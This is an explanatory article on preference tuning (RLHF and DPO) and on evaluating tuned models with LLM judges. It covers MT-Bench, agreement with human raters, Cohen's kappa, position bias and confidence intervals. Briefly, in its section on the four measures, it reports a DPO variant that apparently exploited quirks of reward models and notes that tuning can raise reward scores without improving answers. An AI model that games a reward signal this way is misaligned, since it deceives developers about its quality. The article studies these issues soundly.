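# LLM judges and the evaluation of preference-tuned language models: why verdicts diverge from human preference, and what combining measures can repair

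## Preference-tuned models and the four ways of comparing them

A preference-tuned language model has been trained further on comparisons between answers so that it produces the kind of answer people prefer. This training is a standard part of building a chat assistant. To check whether it worked, developers usually have another language model, the judge, pick the better of two answers, and count how often the tuned model's answer wins. This is much faster and cheaper than asking people. But a judge's verdicts vary from run to run and differ systematically from human preference, so researchers often report several measures together.

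### How preference tuning works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. At this stage, it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B at this stage with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that model, replies to the same prompt in two sentences.

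Developers first train the model on many examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. Preference tuning starts from the resulting model and works mostly on style and on qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Recent recipes add a stage that rewards the model on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes this last stage as the faster-moving field today.

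The raw material of preference tuning is a set of pairs. Each pair holds one prompt, two answers to it, and a mark for the better answer, which comes from a person or increasingly from another language model. In the older method the developers use the pairs to train a reward model. They take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, r, for any answer. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to choices:

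P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices in the data. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

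The same formula works for whole models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) converts a judge's comparisons of answers into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The best tuning of a four-billion-parameter model raised it 176 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning 73.3% of comparisons. The worst settings left it below the starting model.

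With a reward model in hand, the developers let the language model generate answers and adjust it to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was trained on. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

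Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

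r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + a constant for the prompt

Here π is the tuned model's probability and π₀ the starting model's. The constant involves a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and in the difference the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the other:

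loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

If β = 0.1 and tuning makes the preferred answer 150 times more probable and the rejected one 150 times less probable, the two logarithms differ by about 10 and the scaled difference is about 1. The tuned model therefore implies a 73% chance that people choose y⁺.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts preference-tuning methods into online ones, where the model produces new answers during training, and offline ones such as DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset. DPO has many variants, including SimPO, KTO and ORPO, and every new one comes with a claim that its models are better than the last one's, which then needs to be checked.

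### Why such models are hard to evaluate

Unlike a sum, a request for a travel article has no answer key, and no simple program can grade the response. Older metrics count the words that a response shares with a reference answer, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed them as ineffective for open questions.

Tests with known answers still run on a tuned model, but they can miss most of what changed. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 35.2 to 37.3. The average mark that GPT-4 gave its conversational answers went from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. (This was training on example conversations, without preference pairs, but preference tuning raises the same difficulty.)

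Human comparison remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models. Mahadik and colleagues tuned five sizes of one model, each with at least nine combinations of settings, and tested the results on four LLM-judged benchmarks. Few research groups could pay people to judge that many outputs.

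### The judge and its three forms

A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate. In an invented example, the prompt contains the question "How do I keep bread from going stale?", answer A, "Freeze what you won't eat within two days", and answer B, "Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises". It instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then choose A, B or tie. The judge writes: "A gives advice the user can follow. B explains the cause but does not help. Verdict: A."

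Pairwise choice is the first of three forms that Zheng and colleagues set out. They prompt the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. This instruction is not enough, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders. Pairwise choice also requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190.

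In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, usually from 1 to 10. The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models. But the judge may give the same mark to two answers that it could have told apart side by side, and the marks are likely to shift if a different model is the judge.

Grading with a reference answer adds a worked solution to either kind of prompt. A bookshop problem showed why this was needed. GPT-4 found the correct total, $280, when asked to solve the problem alone, but when shown two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it repeated the second one's mistake and declared $295 correct. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the plain prompt. When GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and the researchers added its solution to the prompt as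 a reference, it failed in 3 of the 20. Because the reference was the judge's own work, this method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem.

### MT-Bench

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The second turn builds on the first. For example, one item asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

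The judge usually scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of all 160 scores. A gain of 0.3 therefore means 48 extra points in total. Evaluators can also use the questions for pairwise comparison. To judge the second turn, they put both complete conversations in one prompt, because GPT-4 lost track of earlier answers when the researchers split the turns into separate prompts.

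GPT-4 averaged 8.99 on MT-Bench in 2023, which leaves little room for higher scores. Lambert places the test in the "early chat-phase" of evaluation, before the field moved on to hard reasoning and tool use. Researchers still use it to study training methods on small models. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) used it and AlpacaEval 2, a pairwise test, as its main benchmarks. Others run it to check for side effects. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that six of seven trained versions stayed within 0.25 of the original model's score. Researchers also use the human votes on MT-Bench answers as data. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests judges against them, and *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*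 (2026) uses the benchmark's comparisons to learn which model should receive which prompt.

The questions have stayed the same, but the judge has changed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored the answers. In 2026, *Less Data, Better Alignment* used GPT-4o, *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* used Llama 3.3 70B, and Mahadik and colleagues used a Qwen and a Gemma model. Because the judges differ, a score of 7.1 in one of these works is not the same measurement as a 7.1 in another.

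### The four measures

Comparisons of preference-tuned models draw on four kinds of number.

- Reward-model score: the evaluator runs each answer through a reward model and averages the results. It is cheap and repeatable, but tuning can raise it without making the answers any better.
- Judged MT-Bench: a judge marks the model's answers to the 80 fixed questions, and the average is the score. Each model stands alone, so the comparison consists of subtracting one average from another.
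- Pairwise win rate: a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompts, and the win rate is the share on which it picks the first model's. The figure depends on the opponent, which in AlpacaEval 2 is a GPT-4 version from late 2023, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) describes.
- Leaderboard benchmark: the evaluator takes a model's score or rank from a procedure that many models have gone through under the same rules. Those rules may rest on human votes or on fixed answers.

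To interpret a win rate, readers need to know how ties were counted as well as which opponent was used. *MallowsPO* (2024) counts a tie as half a win, while *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a "win–tie rate", which counts a tie as a full win. A model that wins 34 of 100 comparisons, ties 33 and loses 33 scores 50.5% if ties count as half a win and 67% if they count as full wins. Wins can be weighted too, as in an automatic test in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that counts a decisive win three times.

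The measures can also disagree about the same model. *VC-Soup* (2026) describes a DPO variant that had competitive reward-model scores but low win rates when GPT-4 was the judge. One suggested cause is that the variant exploited quirks of the reward models.

"Leaderboard" is the most ambiguous of the four terms. On a human-vote leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer and only then learns their names. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. A fixed-answer leaderboard, such as Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, collects results on tests with known solutions, without using anyone's preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judged preference benchmarks were consistent with one another but not with fixed-answer benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues found the same split when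 choosing settings for their four-billion-parameter model. The learning rate that scored best on the fixed-answer tests was five times the one that scored best on the judged tests. A claim that a tuned model "climbed the leaderboard" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of leaderboard.

### What one verdict establishes

A developer may tune model A into model B and find that a judge picks B's answers more often than A's. Qu and colleagues give a real example, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO.

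| Measure | Starting model (A) | After DPO (B) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for answer length | 6.8% | 19.2% |
| MT-Bench average | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Average of six fixed-answer benchmarks | 62.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 16.3% |

B does better in the first three rows. The fourth row, from a pairwise test built on difficult user prompts, reverses the order, and the gap is far larger than the error bars of about two points. The scores in that row come from publicly released models that other researchers had trained by the same recipe. All eight tuned models in this test scored below their starting model.

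Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because OpenAI had retired the judge used in earlier work, so the new scores might not be comparable with the old ones. That is a fair reason not to compare them with published figures, but it does not explain the reversal, since A and B had the same prompts, opponent and judge. Arena-Hard differs from AlpacaEval 2 in both its prompts and its judge, and the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

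So a verdict for B shows only that one judge, with one prompt and one set of questions, chose B more often in one run. The developer wants to know whether people would prefer B. The verdict might be a poor guide to that because a second run might come out differently, the judge might favour something people do not care about, or other questions might favour A. Reporting more measures helps only if they do not all go wrong for the same reason.

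## Agreement with human preference and what an 85 percent figure means

People who rely on an LLM judge often defend it by citing Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of items, while the raters agreed with each other on only 81%. The claim that judges match people goes back to these figures. The figures are correct, but they leave out every tie and average over models that differ far more than two versions of one tuned model usually do.

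### The 2023 agreement study

The six models in the study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant at all. Each of the 58 labellers voted on at least 20 questions. They could choose either answer or a tie, with an instruction to use the tie button sparingly. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and a change of winner counted as a tie. Agreement here means the probability that two randomly drawn raters, such as GPT-4 and one labeller, give the same verdict on a randomly drawn question. These are the results for first-turn answers:

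| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

The right-hand column keeps only the items on which both raters picked a winner. For GPT-4 and the labellers, that left 859 of 1,343 comparisons. By subtraction, GPT-4 and the labeller both called a tie on about a third of the other 484, and only one of them called a tie on the rest. Two labellers did no better, since both called a tie on only about a quarter of the items excluded from their own comparison.

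Dropping ties also hides differences between judges. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with voters on 87% of items without ties, Claude on 84% and GPT-3.5 on 83%. With ties counted, GPT-4 scored 64%, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. The two weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed, so about half of their items dropped out. Dropping ties also raises agreement between judges. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, three pairs of judges agreed on 66%, 71% and 76% of items with ties counted, and on 82%, 86% and 91% without them.

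GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, which a judge can do by siding with the majority. Suppose that on every question nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Two people drawn at random then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person on 90%, even if it is no better at assessing quality than most people. These figures are close to the 81% and 90% in the table. The 90% is the fairer standard for a judge, though it is slightly too high because, with few votes per question, each person's own vote helps to make the majority. GPT-4 fell 5 points short of it without ties and 15 points short with them.

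### Distant models and close ones

Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in win rate, agreement without ties rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for those with very different win rates. The high figure is not impressive, because always picking GPT-4 over LLaMA-13B without reading the answers would also have matched most labellers.

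A tuned model and its parent share almost everything they learned before tuning, and two DPO variants with the same parent share even more. Some tuned models far outperform their parent, as the best one by Mahadik and colleagues did, but researchers who propose a new variant usually need to detect a lead of a few points over the previous one. For them, 70% is a better guess than 85% for how often the judge agrees with people.

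If a judge and people disagree on 15% of items, their win rates can differ by up to 15 points, and if they disagree on 30%, by up to 30 points. The actual difference depends on which items the judge gets wrong.

In a close comparison, the direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose people prefer tuned model B to its parent A on 60 of 100 prompts. A careless judge reverses 30% of the human choices at random, 18 of B's wins and 12 of A's, and reports that B won 54. A biased judge reverses only 15 choices, all of them wins for B, and reports that B won 45. The biased judge agrees with people more often, 85% against 70%, but names the wrong winner.

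### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

κ = (a − p) / (1 − p)

Here a is the observed agreement and p is the agreement expected by chance. For each possible verdict, we multiply the share of items on which one rater gives it by the share on which the other does, and p is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

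If the three verdicts, including ties, are equally common, the agreement expected by chance, p, is one third. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people becomes (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.49, and the labellers' 63% agreement with each other becomes about 0.45. Without ties, p is one half, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with people becomes 0.70.

So one judge on one dataset has a kappa of 0.49 or 0.70, depending on how ties are handled. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in model answers, includes each judge's tie rate because judges that use ties at different rates will differ in both raw agreement and kappa.

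Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are spread. When most items get the same label, raters can agree often without telling good from bad. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on models' use of software tools, the two judges closest to each other agreed on 89.4% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.61. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six human annotators agreed on 86.7% of yes-or-no decisions about whether a response broke a given rule, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa is higher in the second study, despite the lower agreement, because less agreement was expected by chance. Solving the formula for p gives a chance agreement of about 73% for the tool-use ratings and about 54% for the rule decisions.

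### The 2026 audit

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest check of judges against human labels so far. It covers about 541,000 verdicts by 21 models from nine providers on three test sets. The MT-Bench labels come from people who compared the answers. JudgeBench covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels mark the objectively correct answer. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is already marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

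| Test set | Items | Kappa, worst to best judge | Mean gap between raw agreement and kappa | Gap that chance correction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points | 8 to 17 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points | 21 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points | 9 points |

Norman and colleagues' main result is that, on MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. They conclude that a judge with "85% agreement" on this test has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which raw figures don't correct for.

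The arithmetic does not support that explanation. Subtracting kappa from raw agreement gives

a − κ = p(1 − a) / (1 − p)

If raw agreement is 85% and chance agreement is one third, the researchers' own figure for MT-Bench, the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement should be about 8 points. If chance agreement is one half, the gap should be 15 points. A gap of 37 points would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is impossible with three evenly spread labels. The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

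The paper defines raw agreement over only the items on which people picked a winner, but its kappa seems to include ties as well. The paper does not state this directly, but it lists three labels for MT-Bench, and a chance level of one third makes sense only with three labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had raw agreement of 85.1% and a kappa of 0.484. If chance agreement is one third, that kappa corresponds to 66% agreement over all items, ties included. GPT-4 had the same two agreement figures, 85% and 66%, in 2023. On this estimate, about 20 points of the 37-point gap between raw agreement and kappa come from including ties, and about 17 from correcting for chance. Correcting for chance first attributes even more of the gap to ties. The other two test sets fit this account, since they have no tie label and the chance correction alone predicts nearly the whole gap.

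A kappa of 0.48 still fairly describes how well these judges predict individual labels on MT-Bench. But 85% agreement does not imply a kappa of 0.48 elsewhere, as the rule decisions in *EUDAIMONIA* show.

The narrow range of kappas on MT-Bench may be more informative than the gap. Despite three years of progress in language models, the best judge of 2026 reached only 0.51, compared with about 0.49 for GPT-4 in 2023. All 21 judges scored close to 0.45, the kappa between two people. When people disagree this much, a better judge can score only slightly higher. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the same models' scores span a range more than four times as wide. The models might have done better with full step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers switched off or limited to keep the comparison even.

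The judges' rankings changed sharply between test sets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, a fall that the paper gives as 14 places in one passage and 15 in another. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by 0.007 on average, while the random choice of 2,391 items alone moves a kappa by about 0.015. The last five judges on JudgeBench all have kappas between 0.27 and 0.33, so Llama's exact place among them matters little.

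The contrast between the two models is too big to be noise, though. Llama and Minimax had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.47 and 0.43) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.28 and 0.72). A developer who picked Llama for its MT-Bench result would have a judge that predicts people's preferences about as well as its rivals but often fails to identify which of two solutions is correct.

### Single items and whole rankings

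Developers usually want to know which model is better overall, and random mistakes on single items partly cancel out in an average. The careless judge above got 30 of 100 items wrong and still put the right model first. Several researchers have concluded that judges can disagree with people on many items and still rank models much as people do.

Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judges re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, and each comparison came with one visitor's vote. The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well rankings matched. It is the share of the 36 model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their hypothesis, with thresholds fixed in advance, was that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median τ above 0.8.

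| Judge | Kappa with voters | τ with voters' ranking | Pairs in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

The kappas were low, as expected, but the median τ was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. Averaging can still help a lot, as the top two rows show. Flash-Lite and Haiku each named the winner in 22 of the 23 model pairs for which the votes gave a clear one. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear result on 14 of these pairs and was right on seven, no better than chance. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result better than the model itself does.

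These kappas are lower than the ones on MT-Bench partly because the test was harder. The nine models were all strong, and each label was a single visitor's vote. The researchers had also removed the visitors' ties, but the judges could still declare a tie. If the first and second answers won about equally often, Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement of about 60% over all items, or 70% on those where it picked a winner, which matches what GPT-4 reached on closely matched models in 2023.

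Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliable on every pair of models. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair and checked how reliably each judge picked the voters' winner. Sonnet remained unreliable on 6 of 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. A larger sample cannot fix most of these cases, because the judge either tended to favour the other model or found almost no difference between the two.

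A high τ is only weak evidence that a judge can reliably compare a tuned model with its parent. A ranking of nine models contains many easy pairs, and a judge can order those correctly while failing on the close ones. Han and Kim cite 2026 work by Brocai and Becker, which found that disagreement on a text-ranking task was concentrated on pairs with small differences in quality. Brocai and Becker find this reassuring because errors on such pairs do little harm to a ranking, but a developer comparing a single close pair can get the wrong answer from one such error.

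### When people themselves disagree

All these figures treat a person's vote as the right answer, yet some votes could easily have gone the other way. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Han and Kim recount that Arena's team had twelve models judge 1,460 comparisons in 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the visitor had voted for it only 60.6% of the time. Because each comparison had only one vote, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement comes from unusual votes and how much from a taste that the judges share but people don't.

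Sometimes a person would accept more than one rating because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most evaluations force the rater to choose one rating anyway. The researchers propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every rating the person would accept.

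They prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the instructions specify what to do in every undecided case. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people choose answer A and 40 choose B. All 100 may hold firm views, or 20 may firmly prefer A while the other 80 would accept either answer and split evenly. The vote is the same in both cases, but a judge that picks B contradicts 60 people in the first and only 20 in the second.

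This can change which judge looks best. In a task about whether comments were toxic, Guerdan and colleagues found that Mistral Small was the best judge when they used response sets and the second worst with forced choices. Across eleven tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected. The tasks involved ratings such as toxicity and relevance, so the effect may be smaller or larger for choices between two answers. A tie option could capture some of the indeterminacy if people used it whenever either answer would do. But the MT-Bench labellers were told to use it sparingly, and Han and Kim left ties out of their sample.

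"Human preference" can mean the majority's choice or the share of people who prefer each model, and a judge that is ideal for measuring one can mislead about the other. Suppose that on every prompt, 55% of people prefer model B's response. B's human win rate is then 55%. A judge that matches the majority on every prompt gives B a win rate of 100%, although it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 55% of the time. This judge correctly identifies the model most people would choose but greatly overstates B's share of the votes.

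Han and Kim suggest that the larger models' agreement with Arena voters may be low because Opus and Sonnet give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they cannot test this with their data. If so, a judge could match voters less well and still be more useful to a developer who cares about accuracy. That developer should use correctness labels and not call the result a measure of preference.

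People agree closely on some tasks, so human disagreement cannot explain every failure of a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators, who reached an average kappa of 0.80 with each other, far above the 0.45 on MT-Bench. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of any two people had an average correlation of 0.97. Two judges with seven and eight billion parameters scored the same answers, and their correlations with the average human score were only 0.34 and 0.28. Both scored the answers too high, by about 10 and 23 points. These were small judges marking poor answers, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

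## Random error in judge verdicts

A judge's verdict is random to the extent that it would change if a researcher repeated the evaluation under conditions they consider equivalent. Suppose a judge always picks answer A when it reads one version of the instructions and answer B when it reads a paraphrase. A researcher who reruns the first version gets A every time, while one who picks a version at random for each run gets A about half the time. An error is therefore random only with respect to a particular kind of repetition. Error from anything that stays fixed across those repetitions is systematic.

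*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, makes the same point with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. Agreement across reruns with one prompt and one model is evidence about that prompt and model only. The tutorial also treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a new measuring instrument rather than an equivalent condition, so its results should not be averaged with those from the original prompt.

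### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Does rerunning the judge average it out? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's sampling | Yes | More runs |
| The hosted model | Server noise yes, updates no | Fixed weights, or reruns at later dates |
| Order of the answers | Only if the order changes between runs | Both orders, or a random order |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Only if the wording changes between runs | Several equivalent wordings |
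| The tuned model's sampling | No | New answers to the same prompts |
| Choice of test prompts | No | More prompts |
| Training seed | No | Training the model again |

A judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison because language models sample their output. The model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable words more likely to be drawn, and at temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons without changing the prompt or the settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two runs. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave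 the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items, which means that any two of its runs disagreed, on average, on at least 26% of items.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, while on 28% it differed from the majority in more than a fifth of the runs. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so verdicts on typical pairs might be more stable. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so the 13.6% includes the effect of position bias as well as sampling.

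Setting a hosted judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the variation in its verdicts, but not all. Norman and colleagues used that setting throughout their audit and switched off caching so that each rerun was a new computation. The average alpha between reruns was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Yagubyan attributes such leftover variation to the provider's machines, where batching and rounding can change a close result. Reruns average this out, but they can't reveal whether the provider will later replace the model under the same name, so an evaluator who judges model A in March and model B in June may have used two different judges.

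**Prompt wording.** Yagubyan also tried a second, equivalent prompt on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Some changes were probably noise, since each majority came from only 20 runs. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared broader changes, such as different prompting strategies, across several languages. The strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, but the combination of strategy and judge explained 5.6%. A strategy that raises one judge's scores may not affect another's, so evaluators need to test wordings on the judge they use.

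**The tuned model's answers and the test prompts.** A judge usually sees one stored answer to each prompt, although the tuned model would write a different one next time. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much this matters. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and the same five models scored every answer. With n questions, m answers to each and K judges, the random part of the variance of a model's average score is

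question variance / n + answer variance / (n × m) + residual variance / (n × m × K)

For Llama 3.3 70B's answers, the three variances were 0.88, 0.24 and 1.13. With one answer per question and one judge, random error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.33 on the ten-point scale. Unlimited new answers and judgments would narrow the interval only to about ±0.21, because the test would still contain 80 questions.

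The judges also differed in severity, which adds a fourth term that more questions or answers cannot reduce. A judge's average score for a model was typically about 0.7 points from the average of all five judges. Only part of that difference cancels when one judge scores both models in a comparison. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the choice of model, temperature and scoring method as fixed. It recommends that researchers report how results change with each choice, because reruns within one set-up cannot average out their effects.

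The training seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. This matters for the claim that one tuning method beats another, but not for the claim that one particular tuned model beats its parent. If a method's win rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, two models trained by that method will differ by at least 4 points about 16% of the time, however carefully anyone judges them.

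### What a gain of four points shows

If a judge gives one verdict on each of n independent prompts and a model wins a share p of them, the standard error of its win rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The three sizes below are those of MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Prompts | 95% interval near a 50% win rate | Interval for a measured 54% |
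|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±11 points | 43% to 65% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 49.6% to 58.4% |
| 805 | ±3.5 points | 50.6% to 57.4% |

If a tuned model beats its parent on 54% of prompts, only the largest test has enough prompts to rule out a tie, which takes about 600. The formula includes the noise of a single judge run, because that noise affects which verdicts come out as wins. It leaves out variation between training seeds and all systematic error. It also treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, which is doubtful for a hand-written list such as MT-Bench.

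Researchers often compare both models with a third one instead, and might report, for example, that tuning raised the win rate from 50% to 54%. Each figure has its own error. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would be ±4.9 points on 805 prompts and ±6.2 on 500, so neither test would establish the 4-point gain.

The errors are not independent if both models answered the same prompts, and the evaluator can use this by comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the two models get the same result against the opponent on 80% of prompts, only the tuned model wins on 12%, and only the parent wins on 8%. The standard error of the difference is then

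√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ), with b = 0.12 and c = 0.08

which gives an interval of ±3.1 points on 805 prompts. The same four-point gain is now distinguishable from zero. Pairing helps here because the two models rarely get different results. If they differed on half of the prompts, the interval would be back at ±4.9.

McNemar's test applies this idea by looking only at the items on which two systems differ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used it in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* to compare successive versions of judges on the same items. Only two of their 18 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A developer who tries many tuning settings needs a similar correction, because one in twenty useless changes will pass an uncorrected test at the 95% level.

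### Position bias

Position bias is a systematic error when one model's answer always comes first, but randomizing the order for each prompt turns it into a random error. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 60% of prompts. If the tuned model's answer always comes first, its win rate will be about 60%, and adding more prompts will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Randomizing the order for each prompt makes the expected win rate 50%.

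Randomising the order of the answers splits the verdicts decided by position evenly between the two models, which shrinks a real lead. If position decides 20% of the verdicts and the tuned model wins 60% of the rest, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. Randomising does not widen the confidence interval, since p(1 − p) is already at its maximum near 50%.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of nearly identical answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. GPT-4 favoured the first position on 30% and the second on 5%, whereas sampling noise alone would have split the inconsistent pairs about evenly. Claude-v1 favoured the first position on 75%, partly because it preferred the name "Assistant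 A". With the assistants renamed, its consistency rose to 56.2%. The test was harsh, since even a person would have struggled to choose between some of these answers.

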